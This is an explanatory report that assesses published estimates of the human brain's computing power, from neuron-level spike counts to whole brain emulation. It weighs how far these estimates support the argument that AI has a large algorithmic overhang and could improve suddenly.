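# Brain compute estimates and the case for a large algorithmic overhang in AI

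## The argument and the quantities it rests on

An algorithmic overhang is capability that existing computers could deliver at once if someone found a much more efficient algorithm. Some people who study the future of AI believe that a large overhang exists today, and their main evidence is the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts and learns language, arithmetic and a trade within a couple of decades. They argue that if the brain does this with less computation than AI companies use to train one model, then the companies' methods are wasteful, and whoever finds a brain-like method could get far more out of existing chips. AI would then improve abruptly. This sudden-jump argument depends largely on how much computation the brain performs, which nobody has measured.

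In this report, an algorithmic overhang means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, calls this a hardware overhang in its reference page *Hardware overhang*, and "computing overhang" is another common name. When the LessWrong post *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* used the term "algorithmic overhang", commenters objected that readers guess opposite meanings for it, and the author agreed that he meant "hardware ahead of algorithms". In the opposite case, the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, and AI Impacts expects the first powerful AI to be costly and therefore rare for a while.

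A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) distinguishes two ways to believe in an overhang. Today's algorithms might reach human-level AI if someone spent enough on them, or getting there might take major insights that no one has had yet. The sudden-jump argument concerns the second possibility.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument has these steps:

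1. The brain learns general intelligence on a modest compute budget. (Contains a brain compute figure.)
2. Current AI spends far more computation on training and gets less for it. (Contains one as well, since "more" means more than the brain.)
3. The difference lies in the learning algorithm. (Contains none.)
4. Researchers can find the better algorithm and run it on existing chips. (Finding it involves no brain figure. Running it does, because the chips have to supply whatever rate of computation the algorithm needs.)
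5. AI capability would then jump. (Contains none of its own, though the size of the jump depends on the gap in premise 2.)

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a current version of this argument, citing the human cortex as proof that the undiscovered algorithm exists. In the earlier and looser version on LessWrong, the author claimed that neural networks are too inefficient with data to beat people at everything, that the brain uses a radically different algorithm, and that a handful of scientific papers could describe it. He estimated that engineers would need up to ten years after publication to get the algorithm running at scale, and that it would take up to ten more before a start-up could afford to outdo the smartest living human with it, a total of up to twenty years, which is long for a jump. Asked how sure he was, he said at least 10%. One commenter gave the claim about data a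 probability of 95%, and the two claims about timing far below 5% and far below 1%.

That post starts from data, which is separate from computation. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* lists several meanings of "efficient" for a learning machine, including energy per operation, physical space, computing steps per task, and the number of examples needed. A student who reads one textbook and then thinks about it for a year uses little data but a lot of computation. So although children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, this does not establish that they use less computation.

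One premise that doesn't rely on a brain figure is that researchers keep finding better algorithms, and there is decent evidence for it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Computing Overhang* gives an older example from outside AI, a benchmark problem in production planning that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000.

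These numbers support the argument less than they seem to. A factor of 43,000 over fifteen years is about a doubling every year. A 100,000-fold saving takes ten and a half years at a factor of 3 a year, and a little under three years even at a factor of 60. Steady progress like this uses up an overhang gradually. A sudden jump requires a large part of the saving to come from one discovery, or from a few close together, and a yearly average cannot show whether it does.

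The last step, from a better algorithm to a jump in capability, is easier to defend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. A company that already owns the chips would presumably want the higher capability, and it could also make copies. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which cheap computing power accumulates before anyone has the software for general intelligence. Once the software exists, its owners copy it across all that hardware, and AIs quickly outnumber people. In this scenario, the jump is bigger if the algorithm takes longer to find.

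### Totals and rates, running and training

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. Someone who does one addition a second on a pocket calculator works at 1 FLOP/s and completes 3,600 FLOP in an hour. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The person with the calculator would need about three million years to do what the chip can do in one second.

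Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. So 10^15 is a hundred times 10^13, and estimates that differ by five orders of magnitude differ by a factor of 100,000.

Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the standard reference on the brain's side of the comparison, gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Labelling one image takes it about 10^10 FLOP, while training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. On the V100 above, at full speed, the label would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training 28 hours. Training takes more because it consists largely of running the model over and over and adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games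 in training. A computer can therefore be easily fast enough to run an AI system but far too slow to train it.

The brain learns while it works, so Carlsmith's method adds an allowance for learning to the compute needed for ordinary signalling between neurons. Estimates for the brain are thus rates, in FLOP/s, whereas a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Multiplying the brain's rate by the roughly 10^9 seconds in the first thirty years of life gives a comparable total, the lifetime learning budget. The claim that AI training is wasteful depends on this total, while the claim that existing chips could run a brain-like algorithm depends on the rate.

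Claims about AI can rest on brain compute estimates that are easy to miss. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". In a footnote, they derive this figure by dividing the projected compute for training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the compute used in a human lifetime of learning. These are about 10^29 and 10^24 FLOP respectively. The footnote states the assumption that GPT-6 will be as capable as a person. Cotra's estimate corresponds to a brain that runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so doubts about that rate also apply to the 100,000 figure.

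### Enough, necessary, or a full simulation

The right rate can't simply be looked up, because published brain estimates refer to at least three different quantities, and people who quote them often don't say which one they mean. An estimate may refer to the computation that would be enough to match what the brain can do, the minimum necessary to match it, or the amount needed to simulate the brain's biology.

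Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts, set out to estimate how much compute would be enough to match the human brain. He explains this aim with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and need to know how many bricks to buy, and you have one old bridge to study. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you won't know the smallest number that would work, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

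This is why Carlsmith finds it easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is required. One believable design that runs on that amount shows it is enough, but showing it is required means ruling out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. He raises this as a caution about his own conclusions, because the considerations that favour lower figures seemed stronger to him than those that favour higher ones, and the asymmetry may partly explain that.

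It is an open question how much less computation a machine would need than the brain uses to do the same tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could be far less. They point out that brains cannot use weight sharing, in which a network learns one set of connection strengths and reuses it in many places. They add that if the best balance between computation and data in AI also applies to brains, a human brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime supplies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, however, told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least some tasks for which the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that had to do everything a brain does could not use much less computation. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

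The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the simulation keeps. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that extreme detail would demand enormous computing power. But this requirement doesn't measure how much useful computing the brain does. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* illustrates the difference: a powerful computer would struggle to simulate three large molecules and the couple of thousand around them in real time, while a cheap embedded processor can perfectly imitate a Z80, the chip inside many home computers of the 1980s.

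In practice, the line between matching the brain and simulating it is blurry because nobody knows which biological details matter to thought. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted started from simple neuron models that have had some success and wanted evidence that more complexity is needed, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that any of it can be left out. With so little evidence, their answers depend heavily on where they started.

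Carlsmith also declines to name the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, because the answer depends on what the computation is for, just as the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for. One of the meanings he distinguishes, the compute needed by a system that engineering and training could actually produce, bears directly on the sudden-jump argument. An amount of compute may be enough in principle, given the right software, even if nobody can develop that software. So even a low and well-supported estimate of that amount leaves open whether researchers can find the algorithm.

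### The range

The estimates that matter for the argument range from about 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of a trillion. The low estimates are of the compute that would be enough to match the brain's performance, and the high ones are of the compute needed to simulate its biology, so they differ partly because they answer different questions. AI Impacts lists published estimates over a wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, but it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and warns that some of the older figures it lists do not look credible.

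With MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 10^29 FLOP for the AI model, a brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s implies that the model uses ten million times as much computation as a person uses in growing up. A brain estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s implies that the person uses 100,000 times as much as the model. The claim that AI training is wasteful compared with the brain therefore looks overwhelmingly strong at the low estimate and false at the high one.

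## Estimates of the compute enough to match the brain: 10^13 to 10^17

The most common way to estimate how much compute would be enough to match the brain is to count the signals that pass between brain cells each second and multiply by the estimated FLOP needed per signal. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and puts more weight on it than on the alternatives. It gives him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

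The signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a neuron fires, a spike runs down its axon, a long fibre whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. The typical size of the push at a synapse is called the synaptic weight, and many neuroscientists think the brain learns mainly by changing these weights.

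Carlsmith reasons that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. A program that sent the same signals in response to the same inputs could therefore replace the cell, even if it ignored most of the cell's chemistry. So he adds up the compute needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other kinds of signal.

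### Counting spikes

For ordinary signalling, the main calculation multiplies three numbers:

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The compute per spike contributes as much to the spread in the estimates as the synapse count and firing rate combined, and it is the least supported by measurement of the three.

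Researchers have a fairly good count of the brain's neurons, about 86 billion in an adult man. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. According to a standard textbook, each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, for a total of about 10^14 to 10^15.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of brain compute assumed averages of 10 to 100. The true average is probably much lower. Recordings may overstate it because electrodes tend to find the most active cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith relies mostly on the brain's energy supply. Lennie (2003) used the energy needed for each spike to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. When he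 chose assumptions that all lowered the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. This is good evidence for a rate below 1, although the experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use rates of 1 to 10. An average of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The low figure for the compute needed per spike, 1 FLOP, comes from a simple model in which a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Low precision would be enough, since most of the estimates Carlsmith cites for the information in a synapse's strength are five bits or less, and a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. The high figure, 100 FLOPs, accounts for how a real spike's effect on the voltage builds up and fades over time. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets 40 FLOPs per spike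 to follow that curve over 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 as a safety margin for anything else the simple model misses, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemicals. Two of the experts he consulted thought that a model could summarise the curve with little compute or leave it out.

The calculation assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second would require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which might take several FLOP. There is a separate dispute about how well real chips can skip idle synapses.

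### Deciding when to fire

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. This step can take about as much compute as the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. In this estimate, a synapse needs compute only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once a second on average, while a simulated neuron may have to check its voltage every millisecond.

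The compute required depends on how much detail the model of the neuron includes. A unit in an artificial neural network adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. That function takes about 1 FLOP, so applying it every 10 milliseconds for 10^11 neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns that biologists observe, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

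These figures span the same range as the count of spikes. The match is weaker support than it looks, because Carlsmith sets the top of each range by judging how much detail would be more than enough. He considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model overkill, and his impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view, perhaps most, would agree.

Simple models predict real neurons fairly well in some conditions. In a review by Naud and Gerstner (2012), the models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. But the experimenters kept these neurons in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron normally receives its input.

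### Dendrites, and networks that imitate one neuron

In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did. Many models leave out this activity and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little to the compute required. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a generous allowance for the firing decision is another 10, for a total of 1,010. If the dendrites sort the inputs into ten groups of 100, and each group applies its own 10-FLOP function before passing a result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more groups than inputs, so even the most elaborate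 arrangement takes only about 11 times as much compute as the simple one.

As Carlsmith points out, the argument works only if the compute estimate already includes processing every input at every time step, and his estimate does not. At one spike per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP at his low rate. If its dendrites had 100 groups and each had to apply its function every millisecond, the compute required would increase by a factor of at least 100.

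An experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) points to a far higher figure. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire. The successful network had seven layers of 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The neuron therefore seems to be hard to predict because of those receptors rather than because of biological detail in general.

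Carlsmith calculates the compute needed to run the large network. Its first layer takes about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, and the other six layers together take about 3.4 million. He rounds the total to 10 million steps, or 20 million FLOP, which makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. At that rate, thirty years of brain activity would take about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, twenty times the figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for GPT-6, and the claim that AI training uses more computation than a person does would be false.

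There are good reasons to doubt that the brain's performance depends on this much computation. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and they treat the size of their network as an upper limit because a smaller one might work. They also required the network to reproduce precise voltages and spike times, which may be more than the brain needs. Earlier studies approximated other detailed cell models with much less computation. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) explained 94% of the variance in one such model with a two-layer network, and Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted another with over 90% accuracy using a single non-linear function of the dendrites' combined input. The tests differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

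A system can also take a lot of compute to predict without being able to do that much useful computation itself. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody can run a supercomputer's programs on a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing what a real cortical neuron can compute by trying to teach it a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for high estimates. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

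### Learning and other signals

The allowance for learning matters most to the sudden-jump argument, and it is also one of the weakest parts of the estimate. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, based largely on the cost of learning rules that researchers already know:

- **Hebbian rules** strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. They cost perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
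- **Gradient descent**, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
- **A model by Benna and Fusi (2016)** gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that it multiplies the cost by 2 to 30.

Energy use gives some support for a modest figure. By Lennie's estimates, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation is proportional to energy, including learning would at most double the compute needed for signalling. This is a weak constraint, though, because a process that uses very little energy can still take many FLOP to model.

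Assumptions about how the brain learns can easily raise the estimate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, which considerably outnumber synapses. A learning rule that updated every synapse each millisecond would require at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Supporters of the sudden-jump argument believe that the brain uses an undiscovered learning algorithm, but the low estimates of the compute needed for learning are based on known algorithms. Carlsmith acknowledges that the brain may learn in a way quite unlike any known model. An undiscovered algorithm could also need little compute per spike, but the argument's supporters have to assume that it does.

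Carlsmith also considers signals other than ordinary spikes, and he expects them to add little. Some chemical messengers drift slowly through groups of cells, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. The brain has about as many glia (non-neuronal cells) as neurons, but by one estimate each glial cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. A simulation might have to update them every millisecond, and they would then add little compute only if they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

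### Reasons the range could be too high

If many neurons carry nearly the same information, a program could model groups of them instead of individual cells. It might also replace a complicated biological process with a simple equivalent. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think elaborate currents in its dendrites and cell body carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition. A computer could do that arithmetic directly.

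Another example is the circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms of the stomach muscles in crabs and their relatives. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit, and very different settings gave similar rhythms. If only the rhythm matters, a program could probably produce it without modelling neurons. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do.

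Generalising from such cases is risky, since scientists may have succeeded with these circuits precisely because they are simple. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers can't yet measure enough of what the neurons do, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. Better measurements might not be enough, either. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor, whose every part they could observe and alter. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

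### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and multiplies the FLOP/s the computer uses for that job by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. This avoids the question of which biological details matter.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled up to 10^14 for the brain. The multiplier is debatable, since Carlsmith finds that the brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's retina estimate by these ratios gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for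 the brain.

Moravec's starting figure is too low because the retina does more than he supposed. It also anticipates motion, adapts to different levels of light, and signals when something predicted fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the output of real retinas, including those of salamanders and primates, suggest about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a human retina, and so 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. But nobody has shown that networks of that size are necessary. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, even before they are scaled up to the brain. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it is a poor sample of the brain for a question about learning.

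For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then has to guess how much more computation the network would need to equal human vision at this task, and what share of the visual cortex the task occupies.

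In his middle case, the network needs 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low case gives 10^13 to 10^14, and his high case gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. These results depend largely on his guesses, which he calls "very made-up". An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that human-level recognition needs about 1,000 times the network's computation but occupies only 1% of the primary visual cortex, one part of the visual system. He takes this as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low. However, the 10^9 FLOP covers only running a trained network, while the visual cortex also learns.

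K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), made similar comparisons with Google's image-recognition and translation networks and with Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. AI Impacts quotes his conclusion that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". Because he used several kinds of task, his result depends less on one region of the brain. But all the tasks were narrow, and he too had to match each to a share of the brain. If abilities such as planning take more computation per neuron than recognising a word or a picture, his figure is too low.

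### Estimates from communication

A computer has to move information as well as calculate with it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how fast the brain can move information in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark that times a search through a huge random network. An edge is a link between two points, and AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain.

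To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers. The median machine traversed 1.9 billion edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per edge. A brain with the same ratio would run at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This is not really an independent check on Carlsmith's range. The edge count multiplies synapses by firing rate, as he does, with slightly different inputs, and the conversion then assumes 530 FLOP per spike where he assumes 1 to 100. The 530 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against communication in eight machines, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain has a similar balance. A comparison with a single V100 chip gives a different answer. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is comparable to the chip's or lower, which Carlsmith notes would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

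### Byrnes's case for 10^14

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have had a few years to improve the software. He starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers each factor.

He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. He believes the higher number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounds up several times and assumes every neuron has as many synapses as a large cortical cell. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have a small share of the synapses. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He counts 1 FLOP for each, partly because he finds one paper's account plausible, in which the dendrites of cortical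 neurons carry out little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs. That would take far less than 1 FLOP per spike.

The total so far is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes then proposes dividing it by a large number, perhaps 100, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of copying neurons. He says he offers the factor of 100 "without justification", but he supports the general idea with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to do so by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

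The analogy works well against estimates that include a lot of biology, such as those based on the Hodgkin-Huxley model or the seven-layer network. It is less clear that it applies to an estimate of 1 FLOP per spike, which leaves out nearly all of the biology and keeps a single addition. If synapses are like transistors, so that thousands of them work together to perform one useful operation, then lowering the estimate further makes sense. Counting 1 FLOP for every transistor that switches would certainly overstate what a calculator does. But if a synapse is like a weight in an artificial neural network, then the addition is a step of the algorithm, and a direct implementation would have to perform it too. Artificial networks do useful work with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which gives some support to the comparison with weights. A practical difference is that we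 know a calculator is multiplying, but nobody knows what most of the brain is computing.

In December 2025, Byrnes added an example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect software imitation of it struggled to make one run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is 1,000 times faster. Less exact imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Giving up perfection therefore reduced the clock speed needed by a factor of about 120, close to the discount that Byrnes proposes. But the less exact imitations still needed a processor about eight times as fast as the console's own. The example shows how much computation a programmer can save compared with a faithful simulation. A discount on 1 FLOP per spike would require a saving compared with the original machine, which the example doesn't show.

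Byrnes's revised factors already give at most 10^14 FLOP/s, so he doesn't need the discount to reach his limit. The result depends instead on his assumption of 1 FLOP per spike. At Carlsmith's upper figure of 100, the same spikes would require 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

Byrnes makes a comparison, for another purpose, that gives a rough check. He estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it. He likens this to a thought that takes 0.3 seconds and occupies 10% of the cortex. If the two were equivalent, the whole cortex would run at about 10^13 FLOP/s. But he calls the comparison vague, and GPT-3 could not do everything that a tenth of the cortex does, so the true figure could be much higher.

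### Carlsmith's credences

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His median estimate of the compute needed to run one specific type of brain model is also around 10^15 FLOP/s.

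Someone could accept both statements and still assign a 40% probability to the requirement being between 10^15 and 10^21. The lifetime learning budget varies by a factor of a million across that range.

Expert opinion is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for finding 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, but he warns that his experts may not be typical. He did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. He interviewed people who worked on relevant questions and were willing to discuss them with him, some of them recommended by other experts. He thinks this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. If it did, his own credences probably lean too far towards lower figures as well.

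## Simulation and physical-limit estimates: 10^18 to 10^25

Most estimates above 10^17 FLOP/s come from people interested in copying a brain into a computer. In 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a software model that behaves as the original would. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take at different levels of biological detail.

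Simulating the brain requires little understanding of how it thinks. A computer with a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each one changes over time could in theory reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if nobody could explain it. But someone who doesn't know which parts matter has to model all of them.

### What each level computes

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions, and focus on three in the middle. A spiking neural network tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each synapse. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and tracks the voltage, ion concentrations and ion channels in each. A metabolome model adds the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in every compartment.

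The estimated compute is the number of items in the model multiplied by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. The table includes a coarser level and a much finer one for comparison.

| Level | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Published total, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
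| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Going from a spiking network to electrophysiology makes each update take 100 times as much computation and requires ten times as many updates. Adding the chemicals multiplies the number of items by 1,000. Finer models need more updates because smaller things change faster. Steps of about a millisecond roughly preserve the timing of spikes, but ion channels open in a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that includes them needs about 10,000 steps per second.

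The published totals are rough. The spiking network total is given as 10^18, but its factors multiply to 10^19. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating a compartment for one millisecond takes 1,000 FLOP, but they multiply this by 10,000 steps per second instead of 1,000. Correcting this would lower the total to 10^21, though counting separately the ten variables they list for each compartment would raise it again.

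A programmer could also save a lot of computation without leaving out any biology. The spiking network updates every synapse 1,000 times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's method does, would reduce the compute needed for the synapses from 10^19 to 10^16 FLOP/s at one spike per second.

The metabolome figure is based on 10,000 updates a second for every chemical. Some reactions inside neurons take less than a millisecond, but others take minutes or weeks. If ten updates a second were enough on average, the estimate would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP/s, about the same as the published figure for the electrical model.

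### When intelligence would require each level

A model can safely ignore small details when the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict the output of a laser without following its individual atoms, because the atoms affect the beam only through a few large-scale quantities. They can't do this with a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level of detail, a model at that level can leave out everything finer.

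A brain-like machine would need a spiking network if the timing of individual spikes carried information that average firing rates lose. Some evidence suggests that it does. People recognise what they see too quickly for neurons to signal by averaging their spikes over time, and some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two spikes came first, even when the spikes are less than 5 milliseconds apart. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. Sandberg and Bostrom still consider the evidence that spike timing is essential to be incomplete.

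A brain simulation would need to include electrophysiology if currents in the separate parts of a neuron affected its output in ways that no short formula could capture. A neuron's shape does affect how it fires, but according to a review by Herz and colleagues (2006), models with only a few compartments can perform most known neuronal computations, except possibly some dendritic processing. Izhikevich's simple neuron model also reproduces 21 biological features of firing, compared with 19 for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which take much more compute. That comparison leaves out dendrites and synapses, so it doesn't show how much detail is needed to simulate them.

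A metabolome model would be necessary only if chemical changes inside each compartment affected thought or learning in ways that a few numbers per synapse couldn't represent. This is most plausible for learning. About 200 kinds of molecule help change the strength of synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't know whether a model has to include the whole chain of reactions. They think a single weight per synapse is very likely too simple, but that a handful of variables would cover most of what biologists have observed. Many of the reactions may do the same few jobs in parallel, which would make the synapse more reliable without adding to what it does.

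In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to require one of the three middle levels. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes, a level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist John Fiala thought a spiking network was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain. He thought fully capturing the contributions of ion channels and chemical messengers probably required the metabolome or something finer.

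These opinions are weaker evidence about intelligence than they appear. The participants were discussing how to emulate a particular brain, preferably with its memories and personality, while the sudden-jump argument requires only a machine that learns as well as people do. Some of their caution also came from ignorance about the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to include more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can leave out. The two participants who wanted to include protein complexes agreed that a mature emulation could mostly run as a spiking network or an electrophysiological model.

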